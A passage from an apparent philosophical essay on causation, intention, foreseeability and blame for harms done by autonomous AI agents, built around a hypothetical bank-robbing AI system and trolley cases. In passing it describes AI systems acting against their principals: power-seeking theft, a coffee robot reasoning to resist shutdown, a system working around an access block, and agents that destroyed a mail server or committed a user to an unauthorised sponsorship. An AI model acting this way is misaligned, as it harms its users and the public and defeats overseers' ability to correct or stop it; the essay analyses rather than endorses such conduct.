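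The developers' causal role is harder to determine. Releasing the system was obviously a cause, but in one of Carro and Lagnado's versions their fault was skipping security tests that could have revealed the problem. Whether this was a cause depends on what they would have done with the results. In another version, the developers run the tests, learn that the system can attack banks and release it anyway to beat their competitors. If the first group would have done the same, skipping the tests made no difference. Courts face similar doubts when a sailor falls overboard and drowns after someone has destroyed the tugboat's life preserver, because nobody can be sure that the crew would have thrown it to him in time.

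The model also leaves out differences that matter morally. In another version, Brown only mentions that he would like to fund a political campaign. This triggers power-seeking behaviour in the system, which robs the bank for its own ends. Under the model, his remark is still a cause of the robbery, in exactly the same way as an order to rob the bank would be.

The verdict can also depend on how we choose the variables. Halpern discusses an engineer who flips a switch so that a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, so the train arrives either way. If we use one variable for the track the train takes, the flip didn't cause its arrival. If we use a separate variable for each track, we can hold fixed that the train is not on the left track and undo the flip. The train is then on no track and doesn't arrive, so the flip counts as a cause. Halpern would rule this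 out because a train that vanishes at a switch is too abnormal to consider. This is sensible, but it makes causal verdicts depend partly on judgments about what is normal, and people have much less experience of what is normal for AI agents than for trains.

### Acts that break the chain

A court that learns that Brown, the developers, the system and the bank's weak security were all causes hasn't learned whom to hold liable. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré tried to shorten such lists in a book of 1959. According to Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, they thought that courts rely on a distinction people already make in ordinary life, between causes and mere conditions. Their view is roughly this:

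1. A cause must at least be a necessary condition of the harm, or a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce it.
2. Of these conditions, only free, informed, voluntary human acts and freak coincidences count as causes. The rest are background, like the oxygen in a fire.
3. Such an act or coincidence causes the harm only if no other one comes in between.

Suppose a man sets a bomb against a prison wall to free some inmates, knowing that it will kill a guard on the other side. He lights the fuse and leaves, but the fuse goes out. A stranger relights it because he wants to see an explosion, and the guard dies. The guard would have lived if the bomber had not planted the bomb, but in law the stranger's act breaks the chain of causation, so the bomber did not cause the death.

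Can a machine's choice do what the stranger did? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the conditions that a later actor must meet. Brown's system clearly meets two of them, since it acted after he did and its act mattered. The others are more difficult:

- The actor must have a motive that the earlier person didn't supply. Brown supplied the goal of making money, though not in the version where the system seeks power for itself.
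- The actor must be seriously culpable, usually because he intended the harm.
- He must act voluntarily and without coercion.
- He must be a responsible agent, which rules out very young children.

The condition that only a responsible agent's choice can break the causal chain probably settles the question. If a toddler had relit the fuse, the bomber would still have caused the guard's death. Most philosophers think present machines aren't responsible agents either, and if they are right, a machine's free choice can't break the chain. A company can't consistently deny that its program is fit for blame and also claim that the program's decision broke the chain between the company and the harm.

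The company might also argue that the robbery was a freak event that broke the chain, as lightning would if it struck the fuse. But lightning rarely strikes fuses, whereas Brown's system was built to choose its own means. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) expects developers to argue in negligence cases that the path from their work to an injury was too novel or obscure to foresee. He replies that developers made their systems opaque and unpredictable by choosing to put accuracy and efficiency first, so they shouldn't benefit from those traits.

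The legal scholar Pinchas Huberman raises a legal version of the responsibility gap. When a learning machine does harm, nobody may be able to trace that harm to anyone's wrongful act. The problem is more about fault than causation, since investigators can nearly always find human acts that led to the harm.

An argument from the law of war comes closest to treating the machine as a cause of the harm. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) considers a civilian hacker who gives a group of AI agents a harmful goal, launches them and walks away. The agents then decide what damage to do and how. On this analysis, the hacker, unlike someone who plants a mine, takes no part in the decisions that produce the harm, because the system makes them after he has left. That may be a good reason to call his part indirect, but it doesn't make him any less of a cause. He also intended the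 damage, and under a common law maxim, no harm is too remote if the defendant intended it. The maxim wouldn't apply to Brown, who intended no harm.

### What follows for users and developers

If a machine's choice broke the chain of causation, Brown's request and the developers' work would become background conditions. The bank's clients could hold only the system responsible, and it can't pay them. Developers would also have an incentive to leave more decisions to their machines, since each one would make them less likely to be held liable.

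California has rejected this result in section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, which the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell announced in October 2025 in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*. Under this section, people who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves by claiming that it "autonomously caused the harm". They can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. So Brown couldn't argue that the machine acted autonomously, but he could argue that nobody would have expected a robbery and that the developers were more at fault than he was.

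That leaves the court to divide the responsibility. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, suggests asking where the machine departed from what the user had authorised. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He said he couldn't pay, and ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The agent had chosen how to pursue the goal Heyneman gave it. Yao compares this arrangement to hiring an independent contractor, where courts ask who controlled the means, and proposes using the interaction log as evidence.

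Brown's case has the same structure, so this test, like Nyholm's questions about supervision, puts more of the liability on the developers. That seems right, but the difference in liability comes from control, and both Brown and the developers remain causes.

If Brown maliciously orders the system to break into the bank, Hart and Honoré's idea implies that he breaks the causal chain between the developers and the robbery, because he is a free and culpable adult who acts after they release their product. This holds even if the developers already knew that the system could attack banks. It is hard to accept that they would then have caused nothing. Some versions of the legal doctrine avoid this result by letting a later act break the chain only if the earlier person couldn't have foreseen it.

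### Doing nothing

Suppose the mine robot detects the runaway train but leaves the switch alone, and the four miners aboard die. Let *D* = 1 if the robot diverts the train and *F* = 1 if the four die. Once the brakes have failed, *F* = 1 − *D*. The robot doesn't divert the train, so *D* = 0 and *F* = 1. Diverting it would have saved the miners, so the robot's inaction caused their deaths, as did the brake failure.

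*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) points out that the standard definition of causation allows the lack of an action to be a cause, as when someone promises to water a neighbour's plants and doesn't. The robot's failure to act therefore doesn't rule it out as a cause of the harm.

But if omissions are causes, every harm has far too many causes. Perhaps a miner on his lunch break could also have reached the switch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the extreme example of Martian spaceships failing to rescue the Spanish Armada. The law deals with this by requiring a duty to act. People usually aren't liable for failing to prevent a harm, unless they have a special status, have undertaken to help or have created the danger.

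The robot's job was to inspect the switch, so the mining company, unlike Thomson's passer-by, arguably took on some responsibility when it put the robot there. The company could reply that inspecting switches isn't the same as directing trains. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* reports that ordinary people blame robots almost as much for refraining as for acting, which suggests that they expect a robot to act, whatever the law decides.

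### When does a cause do harm?

Not everything that hurts someone leaves him worse off. On the most widely accepted definition, an act harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula that a machine could use. They compare how well off the person is with how well off she would have been if the agent had taken some *default action*, such as giving a placebo:

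harm = max(0, *U*(default) − *U*(actual))

Benefit is the same with the two terms swapped. Here *U* measures how good the outcome is for her.

"Counterfactual Harm" uses the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 per cent survive. The second cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent, so the survival rate is the same, but doctors prefer the first because it never kills anybody. Measured against no treatment, the first has an expected harm of zero. The second kills a fifth of the patients who would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. A machine that considered only survival rates couldn't distinguish between the two treatments.

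Beckers and colleagues use a default level of welfare instead of a default action. On their definition, an act harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for her than both the default and some alternative outcome. Reasonable people can disagree about the default. A waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where he can expect one, but not in much of Europe.

They also use Halpern's definition of causation, which matters when something else would have done the same damage. For example, a military drone might mistake a refugee camp for a rebel camp and bomb it when the rebels were about to kill all the refugees anyway. The refugees would have been no better off without the bombing, so on the simple comparison the drone didn't harm them. Beckers and colleagues conclude that it did, for the same reason that Suzy counts as the cause of the bottle breaking.

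A harmful act can still be the best one available. In another of their examples, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car. This injures its passenger, Bob, but much less badly than the collision would have. They call this harm but not *strict* harm, because the alternative was worse for him. Bob disagrees because he thinks he could have avoided both the fence and the stationary car if his car had alerted him. If he is right, alerting him was a better option, and the car strictly harmed him.

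The mine train is different because the person who suffers isn't one of those who gain. If the robot diverts the train, the single miner dies when he would otherwise have lived. The definitions give these results:

| | Robot diverts the train | Robot does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Beckers and colleagues, with staying alive as the default | The single miner is harmed | The four miners are harmed |
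| Richens and colleagues, with doing nothing as the default | The single miner is harmed and the four benefit | Nobody is harmed |
| Richens and colleagues, with diverting as the default | Nobody is harmed | The four are harmed and the single miner benefits |

The bottom row is hard to believe. If the company programmed the robot to divert trains in such cases, diverting might well be its default, but it still kills the miner on the side track. Beckers and colleagues make the same objection with a doctor who follows the guidelines and gives a patient a drug that causes a rare and terrible reaction. The doctor did what he should have done, but he still harmed her. Their own definition gives a more natural answer for the mine, which is that the robot harms somebody whatever it does but harms fewer people by diverting the train.

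Saving four people therefore doesn't cancel the harm to the fifth. Richens and colleagues allow a machine to give harm extra weight by subtracting λ times the harm from the total good. They define harm for one person at a time, but suppose we add it up over all five miners, counting each life as 1, with inaction as the default. Diverting the train scores 4 − λ and doing nothing scores 1, so the robot should divert it only if λ is less than 3. The engineers can't get the right value of λ from the formula.

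### From causation to blame

Blame normally requires causing the harm, but a causal model can't show who deserves it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing describes the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Investigators found software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims about reliability and a weak response to early accident reports. Any one of these might have been harmless without the others. A causal model could include them all without showing how to divide the blame among the people involved.

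It wouldn't show that the machine deserved any blame, either. In the bank model, *H* and *W* play the same part in the equation for the loss, and nobody blames a security flaw. Any morally important difference between Brown's system and the flaw must come from something the equations leave out, such as what the system was trying to do or what it could have known. Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner have added beliefs and preferences to causal models to define blame and intention as well as causation.

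Brown and Nadia resemble the two drivers who ran the same red light. Brown's request caused the robbery and Nadia's didn't, but if he was careless to give a powerful system such a vague order, she was too.

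## Can a machine intend harm, and does it matter?

Henry Brown's AI system seems to have been trying to get the clients' money, whereas a flaw in the bank's security doesn't try to do anything. Many philosophers think that intending a harm is worse than merely foreseeing it, even if the victims lose just as much. If they are right and a machine can intend things, what the system was trying to do could affect how we judge the robbery.

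### The doctrine of double effect

The *doctrine of double effect* goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who used reasoning of this kind to defend killing in self-defence. In its usual form, it holds that an act with both a good and a bad effect is permissible if

1. the act is good in itself, or at least neutral;
2. the agent intends the good effect and does not have the bad effect as a goal;
3. the bad effect is not a means to the good one;
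4. the good effect is important enough to justify the bad one, and the agent takes care to keep the harm small.

Thomson's bystander meets all four conditions. Throwing a switch is not wrong in itself, he wants to save five people, and they would be just as safe if the side track were empty. Pushing the large man off the footbridge fails the third condition, because the trolley stops only if it hits him.

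But the person on the footbridge may not need the man to die, since his body would stop the trolley even if he survived. Foot noticed this problem in 1967. She imagined explorers trapped in a flooding cave because a fat man is stuck in the opening. They could blow him out with dynamite, but nobody would take them seriously if they said they had intended only to blow him to pieces, not to kill him.

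Warren Quinn's 1989 solution was to ask whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in something to further the agent's purpose, and whether the victim is harmed as a result. The person on the footbridge needs the large man in front of the trolley, so it makes no difference that he would be glad if the man lived, whereas the bystander doesn't need the workman for anything. Quinn thought that harm is harder to justify when the agent uses the victim in this way, but not that it is always wrong.

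Quinn's version is also easier to apply to machines. A machine's plan can depend on having a person in a certain place even if nothing in the machine resembles a wish to hurt him.

### What would a machine need in order to intend something?

Deborah Johnson argues that a machine would need a mind to intend harm, and in particular an "intending to act", which she thinks computers can't have. Other critics are less sure what machines lack but don't trust the evidence that they have intentions. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises researchers who describe language models, the programs behind chatbots, as having beliefs and goals when their experiments show much less. It also points out that people can prompt one model to play many characters, so if there were intentions, it would be unclear whose they were.

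We can usually guess what an animal wants, because most animals want food, safety and mates. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that we have no such list for language models. If a model only talks, and it contradicts itself, there may be no action to show which statement it believes. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the philosophers Montemayor and Attah disagree about whether such models even intend to communicate. Montemayor argues that they don't, because they have no goals or motives for communicating. Attah thinks they may in a weak sense that requires only enough freedom to choose between outputs. Henry Brown's AI system is somewhat easier to interpret because it moves money as well as talking.

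The main alternative is to define an intention by what it does. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) summarises an account of intention as "choice with commitment". The account comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, and Cohen and Levesque turned it into logic in 1990. If a woman intends to catch the nine o'clock train, she works out how to get to the station, rules out plans that would make her late, and keeps checking whether she is on time. She doesn't have to intend everything she expects to happen, such as wearing down her shoes on the way.

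On this view, whether a machine has intentions is mostly an empirical question. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) takes the same view of beliefs and similar states, and notes that an AI system would solve many problems better if it had states that worked like beliefs. Talk of such states may be only a useful shorthand for a mechanism, but that matters less here than it does for blame. When a chess program gives up its queen to force checkmate, losing the queen is part of its plan, and we can establish this without deciding whether the program has a mind.

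Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose measuring how far a system behaves as if it had intentions. Evaluators would score it from 0 to 4 for purpose, foresight, self-initiated action, persistence and coherence, and average the scores. An assistant that drafts and revises contracts with little supervision might score about 3, in which case its owners could require a lawyer to approve important clauses. Chiappetta and Mahari haven't yet validated the test. It also gives one score to the whole system, so it can't show whether a particular harm was a means or a side effect.

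### A formula for intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, provide a test for whether an agent intended a particular outcome. They ask whether the agent would still have had reason to act if the act had made no difference to that outcome.

They first define what it means to intend an *action*. The agent must have performed it, had an alternative, and expected it to turn out at least as well as any alternative. This excludes the case of a climber whose hand slips because he is so upset by the thought of letting go of his companion's rope.

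For *outcomes*, suppose the agent does *a*. He intends to affect an outcome *O* if it belongs to some set of outcomes *O′* such that

EU(*a*) ≤ max EU(*a′*, with *O′* as *a* would have made it)

and no smaller part of *O′* satisfies the same condition. EU is expected utility, which measures how good the agent expects the result to be by his own preferences. The maximum is over the alternatives *a′* with which we compare *a*. In other words, if the outcomes in *O′* were going to turn out the same way regardless, the agent could have done something else without losing anything.

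The formula uses sets because people often act for several reasons. If Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead, he might still plant it if he knew one of them was about to die anyway.

An agent intends a *particular* result if he intends to affect the outcome, thinks the result is possible, and prefers it to the other possible results. A surgeon who performs a risky cancer operation intends to affect whether the patient lives. If the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death, because he preferred that the patient survive.

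We can now apply the formula to the switch and the footbridge. Let's assume that

- anyone the trolley reaches has a 0.9 chance of dying, and the five either all die or all escape;
- throwing the switch always diverts the trolley, and the large man's body always stops it, whether or not he survives;
- the agent counts each death as −100;
- throwing the switch costs him 1, pushing a man costs him 20 because it is horrible to do, and doing nothing costs 0.

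If the bystander throws the switch, his expected utility is 0.9 × (−100) − 1 = −91. If the person on the footbridge pushes, it is 0.9 × (−100) − 20 = −110. The expected utility of doing nothing is 0.9 × (−500) = −450 in both cases.

The next step is to take each outcome in turn, suppose it is guaranteed, and work out how well doing nothing would score. The agent intends the outcome if doing nothing would then score at least as well as acting.

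| Outcome guaranteed | Doing nothing at the switch (acting scores −91) | Doing nothing on the footbridge (acting scores −110) |
|---|---|---|
| The five survive | 0, so he intends it | 0, so he intends it |
| The trolley hits the one man | −540, so he doesn't | −90, so he intends it |
| The one man suffers the same fate as if hit | −540, so he doesn't | −540, so he doesn't |

Only the middle row differs. If a trolley were going to hit the workman anyway, the bystander would still have to throw the switch to save the five, but if the trolley were going to hit the large man anyway, there would be no need to push him.

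The bottom row is more surprising, because on this model the person on the footbridge doesn't intend the man's death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner get the same result for Thomson's loop case, in which the agent intends the trolley to hit the man on the side track but not to kill him. But if the model has a single variable for being hit and dying, the agent also intends the death. They think the second model is appropriate if the agent can't even imagine the man surviving.

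This is the same problem as in Foot's explorers case, and the formula doesn't solve it. But Quinn's version of the doctrine needs only the middle row, because the agent's intention to involve the large man is enough to distinguish the cases.

### Degrees of blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blameworthiness separately from intention. It depends on how much more likely the agent made a bad outcome φ, and on how much it would have cost him to do something else:

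δ = max(0, Pr(φ if *a*) − Pr(φ if *a′*))

blameworthiness of *a* for φ, compared with *a′* = δ × (*N* − max(*c*(*a′*) − *c*(*a*), 0)) / *N*

Here *c* is the cost of an action, and *N* is a number larger than any of the costs. The larger *N* is, the less a high cost excuses the agent. The overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value over all the alternatives. Cost matters because we don't usually blame someone for failing to save a stranger if he would have had to give up his own life to do it.

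With the same probabilities and costs, and *N* = 100, the results are:

| Choice | Outcome | Degree of blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Throws the switch | The workman dies | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Leaves the switch alone | The five die | 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 |
| Pushes the large man | The large man dies | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Doesn't push him | The five die | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |

The bystander and the person who pushes get the same score for killing one man, although most people judge them very differently. The score also doesn't depend on how many people die. If φ is "someone dies", throwing the switch scores zero, because someone is equally likely to die either way.

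So a high score means that the agent could have made this particular outcome less likely without an unreasonable sacrifice, not that he acted wrongly. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner intend the measure as only one ingredient of moral responsibility, along with causation and intention. In the footbridge case, responsibility has to depend mostly on intention.

### Finding the intentions of trained systems

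Applying the formula for intention requires knowing the agent's preferences. Engineers may write down a goal, but training can produce a machine that pursues something else. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use this case to show how to infer a system's intentions from its behaviour, by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the system changes what it does. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so collecting the coin wasn't its reason for running there. Agents that had trained with coins in many places changed course, so they had intended to get the coin.

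Ward and colleagues also correct a fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention. A program might recommend addictive videos to keep a user watching. Sometimes he falls asleep with the app running. The program can't influence this, but it gets an even higher reward when it happens. Under the older definition, the program intends him to watch only when he is asleep, because that is the best possible result. Ward and colleagues restrict intention to situations where the program's choice makes a difference. They prove that an agent that intentionally causes an outcome must, according to its own model of the world, be an actual cause of it.

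They then tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When a user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin instead. This suggests it had intended to get him to seek help. In another test, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped giving hints when the user said "banana", but not when the user said "apple".

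The test can also give the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. But perhaps it hadn't recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or perhaps his remark made it more cautious about safety. In either case, the remark changed more than the outcome the researchers meant to guarantee.

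The behavioural test also covers a very broad range of systems, as Ward and colleagues accept. A thermostat stops heating if something else is sure to keep the room warm, so by this test it seems to intend to warm the room. Ward and colleagues prove that the test agrees with their definition based on the agent's own beliefs and preferences if the system always responds to changes in the best possible way and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. The test is less informative for machines further from this ideal. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) nevertheless built benchmarks from the same idea and found that language models can show consistent intentions.

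### Side effects that are almost certain

Courts can't let every defendant escape conviction by saying the harm was only a side effect. Suppose a man puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance. He would be just as happy if the passengers survived, so on the definitions above he doesn't intend their deaths. An English court can still convict him of murder because he knows they are virtually certain to die. Lawyers call this *oblique intent*, in contrast to *direct intent*, which covers goals and means.

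Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, adds this idea to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's framework. If the agent directly intends one result, he also obliquely intends a side effect if its probability is above some threshold *C* in either of two ways:

- Pr(side effect if he acts) > *C*
- Pr(side effect if he acts and gets what he intended) > *C*

The second condition covers cases where the bomb is unreliable. If the bomb has only a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding, the passengers will probably live. But if the man gets his insurance money, they will almost certainly have died, so he obliquely intends their deaths.

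This wider notion of intent can't support the doctrine of double effect, because if the workman on the side track is virtually certain to die, the bystander obliquely intends his death too. Ashton discusses a proposed exception for people whose purpose is to avoid the harm, such as a father who throws his child out of a burning building, knowing she will be badly hurt but hoping to save her life. The exception wouldn't cover the bystander, who isn't trying to save the workman.

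Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, also defines direct intent for machines. The machine must have alternatives, be able to observe the result, foresee that its action can cause that result, and aim to bring it about. The result doesn't have to be likely. An assassin who takes a very long shot and hits his victim still intended to kill him.

The last requirement is the problem. Ashton accepts an "implicit aim" if the machine could have done something less likely to cause the result. This is plausible for someone who fires a loaded gun at another person's head. Read literally, though, the requirement would mean that the bystander directly intends the workman's death, since he could have left the switch alone. It would also mean that a machine intends almost every avoidable side effect of its actions.

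Ashton is more convincing about evidence. In an English murder trial, the judge reminded the jury that they couldn't take off the top of a man's head to look at his intent. A court may be able to inspect a program and find out what it predicted, but some learning programs never explicitly predict the results of their actions. Ashton also thinks a clear test would make it harder for owners to claim they didn't know what their machines were trying to do.

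### Which losses did the AI system intend?

Let's assume that the system's only objective was to get as much money to Brown as possible, as quickly as possible, and that the bank later had to refund its clients.

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its choice can affect the outcome and the outcome can affect how well the agent achieves its goal. The money leaving the clients' accounts meets both conditions, because Brown can't receive it otherwise. The refunds fail the second, because what the bank does for its clients afterwards doesn't affect how much Brown gets.

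| Loss | Does the plan depend on it? | For the system |
|---|---|---|
| The breach of the bank's security | Yes | Means |
| The money taken from the clients | Yes | Means |
| The bank's cost of refunding them | No | Side effect |
| A client's missed rent payment | No | Side effect |

We can check the table by supposing, in turn, that each outcome would happen anyway. If the bank's security were already down, the system could skip that step. If the same money were already going to reach Brown from the same accounts, the system wouldn't need to hack anything. But if the bank were already going to pay out the same sum in refunds, the system would still act the same way.

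A harm left out of a machine's objective is therefore not necessarily a side effect. The system's objective contains nothing about the clients, yet its plan depends on taking their money. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If someone tries to switch it off, it has a reason to resist, since it can't fetch coffee once it is off. It then intends to resist, even though nobody instructed it to.

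A defender of the system might object that its plan doesn't require the clients to become poorer, since Brown would be just as rich if the bank's computers created new money to replace what was stolen. This resembles the objection that the large man only has to stop the trolley, not die. Quinn's answer also applies here if we extend it from people to their property. The system uses what belongs to the clients to achieve its goal, and they lose it as a result.

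The system may still obliquely intend the side effects. Suppose it estimates a 20 per cent chance of breaking in and, if it succeeds, a 95 per cent chance that the bank will have to refund its clients. With a threshold of 0.9 for the probability of a side effect given success, the system obliquely intends the cost to the bank, even though the overall probability of refunds is only 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19. It does not obliquely intend that cost if it never considered refunds.

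Brown foresaw none of these losses, but in the version of Carro and Lagnado's story where he orders the system to break into the bank, the break-in is his means as well.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a real case with the same division. An AI agent was trying to keep a secret for someone other than its owner. It could have asked this person to change a password, but instead it destroyed its own mail server as a means of protecting the secret. It apparently did not realise that its owner would also lose the use of the server, so his loss was an unforeseen side effect.

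### Automating the doctrine

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, wrote the doctrine in a formal logic so that a computer can check whether an act complies with it. The logic has symbols for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. For a trolley case, the program needs

- facts about where everyone is and how the trolley moves;
- a value for each outcome (−1 for every death) and the smallest net benefit that could justify an act (0.5);
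- a list of forbidden acts;
- the agent's intentions.

The program then tries to prove that the act isn't forbidden, that its net benefit is large enough, that the agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones, and that no bad effect is a means to a good one.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program tests whether the harm is a means to the good effect, much as Thomson did when she imagined the victim vanishing. It deletes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the bad effect and checks whether the good effect still follows. In their trolley cases, two people are on the main track. Throwing the switch still saves them when the program deletes the man on the side track, but nothing stops the trolley when it deletes the man on the footbridge.

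The program approved the switch and rejected the push, which failed only the condition about means. The push met the condition about intention because the program had no proof that the agent intended the man's death. This is consistent with the model in which being hit and dying are separate variables.

The proof is only as reliable as the assumptions people gave the program. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord supplied the premise that the agent knew it ought to save the two people, and a rule of the logic turned this into an intention to save them. Someone also had to decide that a death counts as −1 and that pushing isn't forbidden in itself.

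Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that their test for means is crude. It becomes less intuitive when the same object appears in both effects. For example, if someone hits a window with a bat, deleting the things involved in the blow deletes the window too. The program would also rule out turning the trolley in Thomson's loop case, because the trolley wouldn't stop without the man on the track, although Thomson thinks the bystander may turn it. The philosopher Frances Kamm tries to allow such cases with a *doctrine of triple effect*, under which an agent may rely on a harm that helps to achieve his goal as long as he doesn't intend it.

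The 2017 program also has larger gaps. It can't handle uncertainty, although *Strength Factors* (2017) began to add it to the logic. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler later worked on finding the proofs automatically in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (2019). The program also leaves out a condition that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord consider important, that the agent would rather not have had to act at all. Nor can it verify a black box, because if a system reveals nothing about its intentions, there is nothing to check, and if it only reports them, people have to trust the report.

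That is a serious limitation now that the most capable systems are large neural networks. People can instead give such a system the doctrine in ordinary language. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution for a "deontological agent", which follows moral rules whatever the consequences. One article forbids intending harm as a means or an end but may permit harm that the agent only foresees. A constitution is much easier to write than a logical proof, but it can't guarantee that the system will follow it.

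### Does intention settle what is permissible?

Suppose a pilot asks whether he may bomb a weapons factory next to a school. It would be strange to answer that he may if he wants to destroy the factory, but not if he wants to kill the children to demoralise the enemy. The same bombs would fall on the same buildings in either case. Thomson made this objection to the doctrine of double effect, and T. M. Scanlon developed it in his 2008 book *Moral Dimensions*.

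Scanlon thinks the doctrine of double effect confuses two questions. One is whether an act is permissible, which depends on the reasons for and against it. The other is whether the agent decided well, which depends on the reasons that moved him. A pilot who wants to kill children is a terrible person, but if destroying the factory justifies the raid, it does so whoever flies the plane. Bombing a school with no factory nearby is wrong, whatever the pilot intends, because the raid would achieve nothing of military value that could justify the deaths.

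An example from Govindarajulu and Bringsjord supports Scanlon's view, though they didn't mean it to. Two self-driving cars each have to hit either a person or a dog. The first hits the dog to spare the person. The second also hits the dog, but it has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Under their formalisation, only the first car complies with the doctrine of double effect. But surely the second car should hit the dog too. It would be absurd for it to run over the person because its reason for sparing him was bad.

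Defenders such as the philosopher William FitzPatrick reply that we can apply the doctrine by asking whether *some* good purpose would justify the act without using the harm as a means, regardless of what the agent has in mind. Sparing the person justifies hitting the dog, so both cars may do it. Destroying the factory justifies the raid, whatever the pilot wants. But nobody can justify pushing the large man this way, because the only good it does comes from the trolley hitting him.

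I think this reply answers the example of the cars, but it changes the doctrine considerably. Permissibility now depends on how an act would produce its benefits, not on anyone's actual intention. This is mostly an advantage for machines, because engineers can often work out whether a plan requires a victim even if they can't agree on whether the machine has a mind. The change also explains why the automated doctrine could rule out the push without identifying any intention to kill.

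A machine's actual intentions still matter when we decide whether to let it keep running. Scanlon accepts that an agent's intentions help us predict what it will do. The two cars behave identically when they must hit either a person or a dog, but on an empty road only one of them will swerve towards a dog. Intentions also help us predict what Brown's system will do. If its engineers tell it to avoid costing banks money in refunds, it can look for another way to make money without compromising its goal. But if they block its access to bank accounts, which its plan relied on, it has a reason to look for a way around the block.

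## Harm that no one foresaw

Henry Brown never intended his AI system to rob a bank, but he may still deserve blame if he should have foreseen the robbery. The *knowledge condition* on blame requires that a person knew enough about what he was doing, or could have found out. Whether Brown meets it depends on what he needed to foresee. He had no way of knowing that the system would hack Zonda National Bank, but he might have guessed that his vague order could lead it to do something illegal.

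### A kind of harm and a particular harm

A restaurant owner leaves a crate of oysters in the sun and serves them anyway. She can't tell which customers will fall ill, or how badly. If blame required her to foresee the particular harm, she would have an excuse, and so would almost every careless driver. Blame must therefore require only that she could foresee harm of that kind.

This weakens Matthias's argument that people aren't responsible for what learning machines do because nobody can predict it. In his example, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a small child. The makers didn't expect it to learn that, but they knew the toy could gallop and would be around children. They could foresee a collision without foreseeing why the toy would speed up, and they could have limited its speed.

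A critic might object that whether anyone could have foreseen a "kind of harm" depends on how we describe it. Nobody could have foreseen an accident described in enough detail, because nothing exactly like it has happened before, but everybody could have foreseen one described vaguely enough, because we all know that machines sometimes hurt people. The most useful description is probably one that would have given somebody a reason to take a particular precaution. For example, "the toy may run into a child" is a reason to limit the toy's speed, but "something may go wrong" is too vague to suggest any precaution.

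By this test, the developers of Brown's system have a weak excuse. They built a system that chooses its own means, and they could see that they should keep it out of other people's accounts without knowing which bank it would rob. Brown has a better excuse, because an ordinary user can reasonably assume that a product with millions of users won't commit crimes for him.

People can also foresee a kind of harm, take every reasonable precaution and still cause it. An anaesthetist knows that a few patients react badly to anaesthetics. If one of them dies, she can't offer ignorance of the danger as an excuse, but she can justify her actions by saying that the operation was worth the risk and that she was careful. Many accidents with learning machines are probably like this. People know that the machine might fail, though not when or how, so we should ask whether they were right to take the risk.

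### Porter on delegation

In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) describes a care home that uses robots to help its residents stand up. Specialists helped develop the robots, which adjust their speed and pressure to suit each resident. One day a resident called Tom makes a request in an unusual way while a loud lawnmower is running outside. For no discernible reason, the combination makes the robot pull too hard and wrench his shoulders and wrists.

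Porter accepts that nobody may have had enough knowledge or control when the robot hurt Tom. But she denies that this leaves a responsibility gap, because people had earlier decided to *delegate* the lifting to the robot. She borrows a distinction from Scanlon and answers in two steps:

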